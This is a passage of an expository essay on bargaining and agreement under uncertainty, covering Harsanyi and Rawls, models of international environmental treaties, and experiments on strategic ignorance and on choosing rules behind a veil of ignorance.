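This changes if people can act on the news. Suppose the forecast lets the unlucky farmer save part of the crop. If that part is worth more than about 17, the forecast raises both farmers' average payoffs above 7.07, even though it stops them sharing. They would do even better to sign the sharing agreement before hearing the forecast.

### Efficient before, blocked after

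An arrangement is efficient if no feasible alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Whether it is efficient can depend on when we measure people's payoffs: before anyone has learned anything about their own position (*ex ante*), when each person knows only their own private information (*interim*), or when everyone knows everything (*ex post*). *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which they measure payoffs and in whether they allow for people's incentives to misreport what they know.

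Not sharing is inefficient before the forecast, because sharing would raise both farmers' average payoffs, but it becomes efficient afterward, because any sharing would then hurt the lucky farmer. Sharing is efficient at both times, since abandoning it after the forecast would hurt the unlucky farmer. More generally, an arrangement that is efficient beforehand remains efficient as people learn their positions, because a change that helped people in every position they might occupy would also have raised their average payoffs beforehand.

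So the lucky farmer can block an efficient deal. A deal is efficient as long as no alternative is better for everyone, but a farmer deciding whether to sign compares it with having no deal.

A payment can sometimes save a blocked deal. Suppose two towns can build a bridge for 4 each, and it will be worth 10 to one town and 1 to the other. Before they know which is which, each expects a net gain of 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 and agrees. Once they know, the town that values the bridge at 1 would lose 3 by agreeing. But the other town would gain 6, so it can offer, say, 4 for that town's consent. A payment can't save the farmers' deal, because that deal only moves money from the lucky farmer to the unlucky one, who has nothing to offer in return.

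The towns will find it harder to agree on a payment if each knows only what the bridge is worth to itself, since the town that gains more has reason to understate its gain. A rule that depends on people's reports must give them a reason to be honest, and Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule incentive-efficient if it can't be improved without removing that reason. They give an example in which everyone may vote to abandon such a rule.

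People may unanimously vote to change an incentive-efficient rule because incentive efficiency takes account of all the positions people might have been in, while only people in their actual positions vote. Writing the change into the rule from the start may not work either, because people who expected it might report differently. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if it can resist unanimous rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied the same problem by asking how private information interacts with when people commit to a mechanism.

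### Imagined ignorance and real uncertainty

In papers published in 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi defined an impartial judgement of a society as the one someone would make if they did not know their position in it and had an equal chance of being any member, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. If such a person maximises expected utility, they will prefer the society with the highest average utility.

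In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or idea of a good life. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off group. He called this limit on inequality the difference principle.

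Suppose half the people in one society have an income of 100 and half have 16, while everyone in another society has 36. If utility is the square root of income, average utility is 7 in the first society and 6 in the second, so Harsanyi's method ranks the first higher. The difference principle ranks the second higher, because its poorest members have 36 instead of 16.

Risk aversion alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since the square-root utility function already includes some. A more cautious person, whose utility was −1 divided by income, would choose the equal society by Harsanyi's method too. But Rawls didn't want his principle to depend on anyone's taste for risk. His veil hides both people's taste for risk and their probability of ending up in each position. Rawls thought that, for a choice this important, they should secure an acceptable minimum instead of gambling for more.

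Harsanyi thought it irrational to focus on the worst case. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he pointed out that anyone following such a rule would have to refuse a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. He also thought that someone with no information about the probabilities should treat them as equal. Rawls answered that he meant the rule only for the basic institutions of a society. That restriction excludes the plane example, but the difference principle still ranks a society where everyone has 17 above one where half have 16 and half have 100. Rawls doubted that such a choice would ever arise under fair institutions. He may have been right, but this defense makes the principle depend on facts about economies.

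Another of Rawls's arguments is closer to the farmers' problem. The people behind his veil are making an agreement, so they must choose principles they could still honour after learning their positions. He doubted that people at the bottom would willingly accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others could have more. This difficulty doesn't arise for Harsanyi's imaginary person, who ranks societies without promising anything.

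Neither theory predicts how real negotiations will go. Everyone behind Rawls's veil has the same information and reasons in the same way, so their agreement amounts to one person's choice, and there is nobody to block it.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that actual people can agree on a voting rule when they can't tell how it will affect them. Someone voting on a particular tax knows whether they will pay it, but someone choosing the majority needed to pass any tax will face hundreds of later votes and can't tell how often they will lose. Requiring a larger majority protects people from decisions that hurt them, but it makes decisions slower and more expensive to reach. Each person therefore wants the majority that minimises the total expected cost of harmful decisions and of reaching decisions, and people who are equally uncertain about their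 future interests will want much the same one.

Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan later called this a "veil of uncertainty". The uncertainty can be slight, since delegates from a small state know that it will probably still be small in fifty years and can see which voting rules would suit it. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found the argument persuasive but noted that it lacked a formal model, and that game theorists usually study which agreements are equilibria, not how hard they are to reach. Experimenters have since tested whether people choose different rules when they don't know their own positions.

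### Treaties before countries know their gains

The political scientist Oran Young applied Brennan and Buchanan's idea to international regimes, the rules by which governments manage a shared problem. According to Kolstad's summary, Young suggested that countries may agree more easily while they are unsure of their individual net benefits. Richard Cooper drew the opposite lesson from the history of treaties on communicable diseases, in which governments cooperated only once they had largely settled what worked. The two views are compatible because Young was concerned with uncertainty about who would gain, and Cooper with uncertainty about whether anyone would.

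*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models Young's kind of uncertainty. Three countries decide whether to join a treaty to cut pollution, and then each chooses how much to cut. Each country pays y²/2 to cut y units and gains b from every unit cut by any country, including itself. The countries know the three values of b, say 1, 2 and 3, but not which country will have which.

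A country outside the treaty cuts b units, which is best for itself. Members maximise their combined payoff, so each cuts the sum of their b values. Before any country knows its own b, it expects b to be 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units at a cost of 18 and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. With no treaty, each cuts 2 units and expects a payoff of 2 × 6 − 2 = 10.

If one country stays out, it cuts 2 units and the other two cut 4 each. It then expects 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, the same as it would get by joining. So the full treaty is stable only if an indifferent country joins, which Finus and Pintassilgo explicitly assume in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. The tie occurs whatever the expected value of b, and even a tiny cost of membership would make staying out the better choice.

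If the countries learn their values before deciding whether to join, their payoffs are as follows:

| | Country with b = 1 | Country with b = 2 | Country with b = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three join | 0 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Only the last two join | 10.5 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 9.67 |

The first country leaves because it gets 10.5 outside the treaty and 0 inside. The second then leaves too, because leaving gives it 10 instead of 9.5, so there is no treaty. A country that expects to learn before negotiating therefore has an average payoff of 9.67 instead of 18. With values of 1, 2.2 and 2.8, the last two countries would stay together, since a pair is stable as long as the larger value is at most about 1.41 times the smaller.

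Na and Shin concluded that countries are more likely to form a coalition if they negotiate early, while their circumstances still look similar, and that better scientific information may make society worse off. The countries in their model, unlike the farmers, don't care about risk. They lose from better information because it breaks up a treaty that would have raised their total payoff from 29 to 54.

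That resembles the towns' problem with the bridge, and the same remedy works. If the third country pays the first 11, the first does better by staying than by leaving, the second still gets 18, and the third keeps 25, more than the 22.5 it would get outside the treaty. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, showed that such payments overturn the three-country result. In this example, they make the treaty more secure after learning than before, when every country is indifferent about leaving.

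Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, called the full treaty an artefact of assuming only three countries. In a model of this kind, at most three countries join, even if there are two hundred.

### When learning first does better

Suppose instead that all three countries will have the same b, either 1 or 3 with equal probability. If they must act before finding out, each again gets 18. If they learn first, each gets 4.5 when b is 1 and 40.5 when b is 3, for an average of 22.5. Learning b doesn't give them conflicting interests, and it lets them cut more when cutting is worth more.

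Finus and Pintassilgo compared several such cases, with any number of countries. The countries learn before joining, after joining but before deciding how much to cut, or not until it is too late to matter. For treaties among four or more countries, their rankings by total expected payoff are:

| What is uncertain | Can members pay one another? | What does best |
|---|---|---|
| How much all countries gain | Makes no difference | Learning, before or after joining |
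| Which countries gain most | No | Not learning; learning before joining is worst |
| Which countries gain most | Yes | Not learning with up to nine countries; learning before joining with ten or more |
| Which countries have the highest costs | No | Learning after joining |
| Which countries have the highest costs | Yes | Learning, before or after joining |

Payments between countries help more when the countries differ more, because spreading the cuts sensibly then saves more. Learning about costs helps for a similar reason, since it shows where pollution is cheapest to reduce. Na and Shin's result therefore depends on the assumptions that countries are uncertain about who benefits and that they do not pay each other. Both assumptions hold in some real negotiations, but governments that fund climate research usually learn about the size of the problem and the cost of solving it at the same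 time.

Kolstad found that uncertainty by itself made treaties smaller, and that learning could make them larger or smaller. Kolstad and Ulph modelled countries that each choose whether to pollute, without knowing how much damage pollution does to them all. They found that countries that learn the damage before joining form the largest treaties on average, but generally end up worse off than if they had learned nothing.

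For example, suppose each of twenty countries saves 1 by polluting, and each country's pollution costs every country either 0.55 or 0.15, with equal probability. Treaty members stop polluting only if together they spare each member more damage than the 1 it would save by polluting. That takes two members if the damage is 0.55 and seven if it is 0.15. In any larger treaty, a member would gain by leaving while the others still kept from polluting. If the countries learn the damage before they decide whether to join, the treaty has 4.5 members on average and an average total gain of 17. If they don't, and act on the average damage of 0.35, the treaty has only three members but an average total gain of 18. Learning first lowers the average gain because it makes the treaty smallest when pollution does the most harm.

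Uncertainty can also encourage countries to join an environmental agreement if their own pollution affects the risk. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, found that full cooperation was possible in their model only with this kind of uncertainty.

### Keeping the agreement afterwards

If the farmers agree to share equally, the lucky one still has to hand over 50 after the storm, and keeping that 50 would raise the farmer's payoff from 7.07 to 10. The contract works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 50. A smaller penalty still allows some sharing. If a court can impose a penalty of only 20, the lucky farmer will hand over up to 20, so a contract for that amount leaves the two with 80 and 20. Their average payoff is then 6.71, most of the way from 5 without sharing to 7.07 with equal sharing.

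They might manage without a court if a similar storm comes every year and is equally likely to hit either farm each time. If a lucky farmer refuses to share and the other never shares again, the first gains 2.93 now but loses 2.07 on average in every later year. Sharing is worthwhile if, every year, the chance that they will still be neighbours the next year is at least 59%.

That solution depends on positions being drawn afresh each year, but a country that discovers it gains little from cutting pollution will probably gain little next year too. In the three-country example, the first country gets 0 in the treaty and 5.5 with no treaty, so the others can't keep it in by threatening to dissolve the treaty. Proposals for early agreements on AI face a similar difficulty if the developer that takes the lead is likely to keep it.

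In Na and Shin's model, countries avoid the problem because they make their cuts before they learn their values. That seems unrealistic for a treaty meant to last decades. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, countries that learn their values after joining still have to choose their cuts, but they can't leave. If they could, they would be in the same position as countries that learned before joining. In the example, keeping the first country in the treaty would take a penalty of 5.5 if its departure ended the treaty, or 10.5 if the other two continued without it.

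Fujita argued that treaties need a rule under which everyone stops cooperating if any country leaves. Before learning, the rule would remove the tie by cutting the payoff from leaving from 18 to 10. But the two remaining countries would get 12 each by continuing to cooperate and 10 by stopping, so they would have reason to ignore the rule. Kolstad raised the same doubt about threats to disband a treaty. After learning, the rule also has to come with payments, because the first country prefers no treaty to being in one without payment.

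*A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (Karp and Zhao, 2006) suggested letting members miss their targets if they paid a fine. A country worried that its costs might turn out very high could then join knowing the most it could lose, and in their model this increases the number of members. Someone still has to enforce the fine, but collecting a limited sum may be easier than forcing a government to meet a target it can no longer afford.

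## Experiments on refusing information in bargaining

Poulsen and Roos ran their demand game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen in 2006, with 100 points to divide in each round. Their theory predicts that B will refuse to see A's demand only if A can observe the refusal.

Each participant kept the same role for 15 rounds and played each one with a randomly chosen partner. After every round, both players learned what each had demanded, whether B had looked and what they had earned. A hundred points were worth about $3.60, and participants earned an average of about $31, including a show-up fee. Everyone had to answer test questions about the rules correctly before anyone could start.

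Poulsen and Roos varied when B decided whether to look, and whether A knew the decision:

| Rules | People | How often B refused to look |
|---|---|---|
| B decides first, and A sees the decision | 72 | 70.7% |
| B decides first, but A does not see the decision | 44 | 18.2% |
| B decides after A has made a demand | 64 | 11.2% |
| B always sees A's demand | 74 | no choice |

When A could see whether B looked, the share of B players who refused to look rose by about 3.5 percentage points per round, from under 40% at first to more than 85% by the end. When A couldn't see this, most B players looked from the start. So people quickly understood that free information is useful when the other player can't react to their having it, but needed several rounds to learn that it can otherwise hurt them. *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010), the journal version, describes them as learning "only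 after substantial time".

B players seem to have learned to refuse information partly by trial and error. Those who had earned more by refusing in earlier rounds were more likely to refuse again. In most versions of the analysis, refusals also became more common over time regardless of earnings, which Poulsen and Roos attribute to a better understanding of the game. Players had 15 attempts in 45 minutes, whereas a tenant might negotiate with a landlord only once every few years. Each session also had only about 18 people, so partners met repeatedly and a habit of splitting equally could spread among them.

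People may find it harder to learn this in more complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two firms chose when to set their output. Moving early was the better choice whatever the other firm did, but a substantial proportion of players waited, and that proportion fell very slowly. People may also like information too much. Gehrig, Güth and Levínský (2003), in *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, let bargainers acquire information about what the other side would get if there was no deal, and found that they acquired too much in every version of the experiment.

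### What B gained by not looking

Refusing to look in full view of A raised B's earnings, but by much less than the model predicts:

| | A's average demand | B's average demand | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses, and A sees this | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B looks, and A sees this | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B refuses, but A does not see this | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
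| B looks, but A does not see this | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B refuses after A's demand | 59.5 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| B looks after A's demand | 59.5 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 34.6 |
| B always looks | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

When B visibly refused the information, A demanded exactly 50 in 90% of cases and B did so in 88%. The assumption that players would settle on the equal split was therefore mostly accurate in this experiment.

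The model's other prediction was that A would demand 99 or 100 from a B who looked, but A players asked for only about 63 on average. They had good reason not to ask for much more. In the sessions where B always looked, 22% of B players answered a demand of 65 by asking for more than the remaining 35, which left both players with nothing. That share was 32% for a demand of 70, 35% for 75 and 70% for 80. A therefore earned about 51 on average by demanding 65 but only 24 by demanding 80.

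As a result, B gained about 15 points by visibly refusing to look, compared with 49 in the model. Some of those 15 points could reflect the kind of person who refused, so comparing whole sessions is safer. B players averaged about 42 points in sessions where they could visibly refuse and 34.6 in sessions where they had to look. A players averaged about 46 and 48.9 respectively, so they lost much less than B players gained. Most of B's gain came from fewer failed deals, whereas in the model all of it comes from A.

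Refusing to look hurt B when A couldn't see the refusal. B typically asked for about half while A asked for 60, and B averaged 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for B players who looked.

### Proposers who do not know what they are offering

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, studied people who didn't know how their offers would affect the other side. A proposer chose between an option that paid the proposer €6 and one that paid the proposer €4. The responder could accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. What the responder would get depended on which of two equally likely states applied:

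| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **€6 option** | proposer 6, responder 1 | proposer 6, responder 5 |
| **€4 option** | proposer 4, responder 5 | proposer 4, responder 1 |

The 592 participants, mostly students in Cologne, each played once. Responders always knew the state and said how they would answer each option before learning which one the proposer had chosen.

Proposers knew the state in one treatment and didn't in another. When interests conflicted, 9 of the 16 informed proposers offered the €6 option, and 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept it. Without the information, 15 of 16 proposers offered it and 15 of 16 responders were willing to accept it. Across both states, uninformed proposers earned an average of €5.69 and informed ones €5.19. The difference in earnings is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in acceptance is less certain because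 each group had only 16 responders.

Conrads and Irlenbusch present this as support for Schelling's view that ignorance can be an advantage. It does support it, but the ignorance worked differently from B's in the demand game. A responder who cared only about money would accept €1 from anyone, so ignorance would not help the proposer. It helped here because many responders will give up €1 to punish someone who knowingly treated them badly, but few will do so when the bad treatment resulted from chance. This fits Huang et al.'s finding, in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, that how fairness affects a negotiation depends on what the parties know.

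### When the proposer chooses ignorance

In three more treatments, proposers could find out the state for free. Conrads and Irlenbusch expected nearly all of them to do so, and expected responders to be just as hard on someone who had deliberately looked away as on someone who had looked. Both expectations turned out to be at least partly wrong:

| What the responder knew | Proposers who chose not to know | Would accept €1 from an informed proposer | Would accept €1 from an uninformed proposer |
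|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the proposer had looked | 24% | 14 of 35 | 7 of 12 |
| Whether the proposer was informed, but not whether an uninformed one had tried to look | 24% | 8 of 20 | 21 of 31 |
| Neither | 12% | 8 of 16 overall | 8 of 16 overall |

In the middle treatment, attempts to learn the state failed half the time. Of the 63 proposers who ended up uninformed, 25 had chosen not to know and 38 had tried to find out and failed. Responders could not tell the two groups apart, so they could not punish only deliberate ignorance. A responder who rejected a bad offer from an uninformed proposer was probably punishing someone who had tried to find out.

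This protection weakens as more proposers use it. If half of them chose not to know, two thirds of the uninformed proposers would be deliberately ignorant, and responders would have less reason to give them the benefit of the doubt.

The samples are small, though. The rise in acceptance from 7 of 12 to 21 of 31 could easily be chance, and so could the difference between 14 of 35 and 7 of 12. The difference between 8 of 20 and 21 of 31 is more convincing but still falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Conrads and Irlenbusch also asked the 35 responders who faced an informed proposer what they would have done if the proposer had chosen not to know. Of these, 60% said they would have accepted the €1, whereas 40% actually did. This also suggests that responders are more willing to accept when the proposer has chosen not to know, but the question was hypothetical.

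It is also doubtful that choosing ignorance raised proposers' earnings. In the middle treatment, uninformed proposers earned €5.20 on average and informed ones €4.83, but the gap nearly disappears when we use the acceptance rates to compare the best strategy for each. An uninformed proposer who offered the €6 option would average €4.94. An informed proposer who offered the €4 option when interests conflicted and the €6 option when they agreed would average €4.86. When responders knew for certain whether the proposer had looked, the same calculation gives €4.75 for the uninformed proposer and €5 for the informed one, so looking was slightly better.

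Proposers who never had the chance to look did much better. By the same calculation, they could expect €5.81, compared with €5.06 for proposers who received the information automatically. In this experiment, ignorance helped proposers mainly when they obviously hadn't chosen it.

Being able to choose whether to learn the state may also have hurt the proposers who did so. 40% of responders would accept €1 from a proposer who had chosen to find out the state, compared with 69% when the proposer had learned it automatically. A bad offer seems worse when the proposer chose to learn its effects than when the proposer was simply told.

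Proposers disagreed about whether ignorance would help them. When responders could see the choice, 23 proposers, about a quarter, chose without any practice not to know. Of these, 19 thought responders would accept the €6 option from them, but only 10 thought responders would accept it if the proposer had looked. Proposers who looked tended to believe the opposite.

Some proposers who chose ignorance may have been protecting their own consciences rather than seeking a strategic advantage. However, only 4 of 32 proposers chose ignorance when the responder would never find out, compared with 23 of 95 when the responder would find out. This suggests that some had a strategic motive, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

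### Learning the lowest offer the other side will take

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, had responders set their minimum acceptable offer in advance. At the same time, proposers decided whether to see that minimum, for free, before making an offer.

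Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 100. If the proposer sees that the responder's minimum is 99, offering 99 and keeping 1 is better than getting nothing. A responder who expects the proposer to look should therefore ask for almost everything. The proposer would be better off if looking were impossible, but has no reason not to look, because the responder can't react to whether the proposer looks. This is much like B's secret look in the demand game.

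Many proposers did not behave this way. According to Conrads and Irlenbusch's summary, a third of them stayed uninformed and offered half. More proposers looked as the experiment went on, but most who looked refused to offer more than half. For example, they would match a minimum of 30 but would not give 70 to a responder who demanded it, even though refusing meant getting nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Poulsen and Tan (2004) called this use of the information "self-servingly fair" and found that making the information available caused more deals to fail.

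Responders gained from proposers' ability to look, but much less than the theory predicts. If a third of proposers offer half without looking, and most of the others refuse to offer more than half, fewer than a third will pay 99. A responder who asks for 99 therefore averages less than 33, while one who asks for 50 gets about 50.

In a single round, a proposer who turns down 30 because the responder wants 70 gives up 30 and gets nothing in return. But a responder who expects this refusal will ask for less. A reputation for refusing unfair terms therefore protects proposers much as a commitment would, and makes it safer for them to look at the responder's demand.

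### Not wanting to know that an offer is unfair

Responders can also choose not to learn whether an offer is fair. *Deliberately Ignoring Unfairness* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed the choices of 1,370 Americans who took part online. Each received an offer of 10¢ or 30¢. Some learned straight away that the proposer was dividing 100¢. Others knew only that the total was either 100¢ or twice the offer, which would make the offer an equal split, and they could find out which for free.

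About 53% of those with a choice decided not to find out. They rejected only 6% of unfair offers, compared with 39% for those who did find out.

This could be a form of self-control. Someone who wants the 10¢ but knows that an unfair offer will make them angry enough to refuse may prefer not to know what the offer is, like the person who is better off not knowing there is cake in the house. That isn't strategic ignorance in the sense used here, because the proposer doesn't find out whether the responder looked, so can't react.

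This kind of ignorance could be a strategic handicap if proposers could see it. At the rejection rates above, a proposer who keeps 90¢ and offers 10¢ would average about 85¢ from responders who don't look, but only 55¢ from those who do. An equal split earns the proposer 50¢, so a proposer who knew the responder wouldn't look would have much more reason to make the unfair offer.

The evidence for self-control is weak. If looking away stopped people from rejecting offers, those who could look away should have rejected fewer. They rejected 21% of unfair offers, compared with 19% for people who learned the total automatically. The margin of error allows for a reduction of little more than one percentage point.

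Offer and colleagues conclude that people mostly sorted themselves, with those willing to punish an unfair proposer choosing to find out whether punishment was warranted and the rest choosing not to. Not finding out may still have calmed some people, while others became more likely to reject because they suspected proposers of hoping that nobody would check. These two effects could have cancelled out.

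Many participants who stayed ignorant may not have cared how much money the other person had. In a pilot study, 25% stayed ignorant when they could click a button to reveal the amount. With a "Proceed" button already selected and different instructions, which said among other things that the other person would not learn whether they had looked, 64% stayed ignorant. In the main experiment, participants who looked tended to agree that they wanted to know about possible inequality. *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers*, the published version, reports that those who didn't look agreed less strongly that they wanted *not* to know, which suggests indifference more than an effort to avoid temptation.

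The self-control explanation also depends on why people reject unfair offers. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* distinguishes two accounts. People may prefer an equal outcome or punishing the proposer to a small gain, or anger may override what they want. Only someone who expects to regret the rejection has a reason to avoid the knowledge, because someone who would calmly pay 10¢ to punish an unfair proposer has every reason to look.

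### How clearly the other player must see the move

In the Copenhagen experiment, A either saw B's decision perfectly or didn't see it at all. Huck and Müller tested intermediate cases, using four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's that varied in signal quality. Among experienced players, they found no support for Bagwell's prediction that any noise eliminates the leader's advantage. Their working paper reported some support for van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, in which the leader keeps most of that advantage.

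Bagwell's result depends on the follower being certain of the leader's choice before seeing the signal, and a little doubt is enough to overturn it. With his payoffs, the follower should match whichever choice by the leader seems more likely. If the signal is right 99% of the time, a follower who already thought there was more than a 1% chance of the leader choosing S should act on a report of S. Real followers are rarely certain enough about a stranger to put the chance lower than that. If the signal is right only 75% of the time, the follower's prior belief must be above 25%, so a leader whose move is hard to see relies more on what the follower already expects.

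The Copenhagen results suggest that B's refusal to look need not be very clear to A either. A averaged about 51 by demanding 65 from a B who looked, and could expect about 50 by demanding 50 whether or not B looked. If a B who hasn't looked always asks for 50, A should demand 65 only when at least 98% sure that B is looking. In the model, A should demand 99 once the chance that B is looking exceeds about 51%. Real B players need much less proof of their ignorance because they often reject large demands.

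A players didn't seem to appreciate this. When they couldn't see B's decision, they asked for 60 on average and earned about 42. They would probably have done better by asking for half.

### Higher stakes

The stakes were small for all of these participants. Punishing a proposer cost responders in Cologne €1 and some of the Americans 10¢. Most participants in Copenhagen and Cologne were students, and about half of those in Cologne were studying economics or business. The Americans were older, averaging 41, but they were answering an online survey for small payments.

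If people are less willing to reject bad deals when the sums are large, larger stakes might make ignorance more valuable in one experiment and less valuable in another. In the demand game, A could safely demand more from a B who looked, so B would gain more by visibly refusing to look, up to the 49 points in the model. In the Cologne experiment, responders would accept the worse option even from a proposer who knew how it would affect them, so the proposer would gain little from not knowing.

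## Experiments on choosing rules before positions are known

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, asked groups of five students to agree on how to divide money before they knew who would get the larger shares. They report 98 of these experiments, at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland.

Each student first read about four principles. A group could maximise the lowest income, which stood for Rawls's difference principle, or maximise the average income, which stood for Harsanyi's view. It could also maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or after limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. In a sample problem with four possible distributions of yearly household income, each principle could lead to a different one:

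| Principle | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,750 |
| Highest average with a minimum of $14,000 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $19,850 |
| Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $19,150 |
| Highest minimum | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,050 |

The averages assume that the five income classes, from the top down, contain 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10% of households. Those shares come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which uses a 34-group version of the experiment as the human baseline for a replication with AI agents. Guaranteeing $14,000 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and reduces the average income by $900.

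The students took a test on the principles and then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which one to adopt. If they agreed unanimously in a secret ballot, each drew an income at random from a distribution that fitted their principle. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. All seven failures were in Warsaw, where the experimenters had inadvertently cut the discussion to five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. About three quarters of all groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the highest minimum.

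That is a lot of agreement, but no group in these experiments chose a principle after learning who would be rich, so we can't tell how much of it came from uncertainty about their positions. The students were also playing for small sums, and any one of them could prolong the discussion. Other experiments have compared choices made before and after people learn their positions, but most tested just one of three claims: that people choose fairer rules when they don't know their positions, that they agree more readily, or that they keep the agreement afterwards.

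### Whether people choose fairer rules

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, recruited 2,508 people online for a tree-harvesting game. Each participant played with three computer bots, which most took for people. Some of the four positions gave much bigger harvests than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-placed players or help the best-placed ones to collect as many trees as possible. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning their position, and others afterwards.

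An odds ratio above 1 in this table means that people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose help for the worst-placed:

| Study | People recruited | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Participants know the others are bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
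| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | no clear effect |

If half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-placed, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of the uninformed ones did. The two large studies are the most precise, so the estimate of 9.3 is probably too high.

The last study suggests that wording matters. In the other studies, the label for one principle mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players, which may have reminded people of fairness. But the last study had only 235 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

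Participants' own explanations also suggest that fairness mattered. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in uninformed participants' choices, and attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, and some may have cited fairness because it is an easy justification.

The veil can also lead people to maximise the total. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Considering a dilemma as if they didn't know which of those affected they would be made people more likely to favour the greater good when they then answered the ordinary version. This happened in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more effective charity and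 a less effective one. Huang and colleagues concluded that neither practice with probabilities nor perspective-taking in general could explain the effect.

The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who is equally likely to be any of six people has a five-in-six chance of surviving if five live and one dies, so self-interest alone favours saving the five. With trees or money, the same person may care more about avoiding a very bad share than about the average. "More impartial" therefore describes the effect better than "more equal". *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) later found that this reasoning made people's views on who should get a scarce ventilator less self-serving.

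According to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), some studies find that people who choose before learning their role tend to be more considerate, but other studies find mixed effects or none.

### Whether groups agree more readily

Participants in Weidinger's and Huang's experiments each chose alone, so neither experiment can show whether uncertainty makes agreement easier. *Strategic choices for redistribution and the veil of ignorance* (Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt, 2014) comes closer to testing this. Over many rounds, 170 people in Hamburg chose one of three rules for dividing what they earned from an investment. They could keep their own earnings, pool them and split them equally, or pool them and share in proportion to what each had invested. In each round, the members of a group who picked the same rule divided their earnings under it.

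A person's investment was equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.2, 3 or 5. Some participants knew their own factor before choosing a rule, some had a hint, and some knew nothing:

| What people knew about their own factor | Keep own earnings | Share in proportion to investment | Split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| A hint | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Nothing | 35% | 49% | 16% |

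People who didn't know their factor chose to share much more often than people who did. Among those who knew, 97% of people with a factor of 5 kept their own earnings, compared with 22% of people with a factor of 1.2.

But people agreed less on a rule when they were uncertain about their positions. By these figures, two choices picked at random would match 52% of the time with full knowledge and 39% of the time with no knowledge. Buchanan and Tullock's argument suggests that uncertainty should increase agreement, since people who are equally uncertain should want much the same rule.

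One reason may be that the participants did not feel equally uncertain. Those who knew nothing about their next factor were more likely to choose sharing if their last one had been 5, although each draw was independent. They seem to have expected their luck to change.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that bargaining is easier before people know their positions, because nobody in Hamburg had to reach an agreement. People who disagreed could use different rules. The match rate was high under full knowledge because people with factors of 3 and 5 both preferred to keep their money. If the group had needed to decide unanimously, the people with a factor of 1.2 might well have held out.

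A direct test would have groups bargain over a tax or a way of sharing costs, tell only half the groups who will occupy which position, and count how many groups in each half fail to agree. Experiments on choosing a voting rule are also rare. Hoffer and Niederjohn let groups choose any rule from a single leader's decision to unanimity. They knew of only one earlier experiment in which a group could set its own voting rule, and that experiment offered only simple majority and unanimity.

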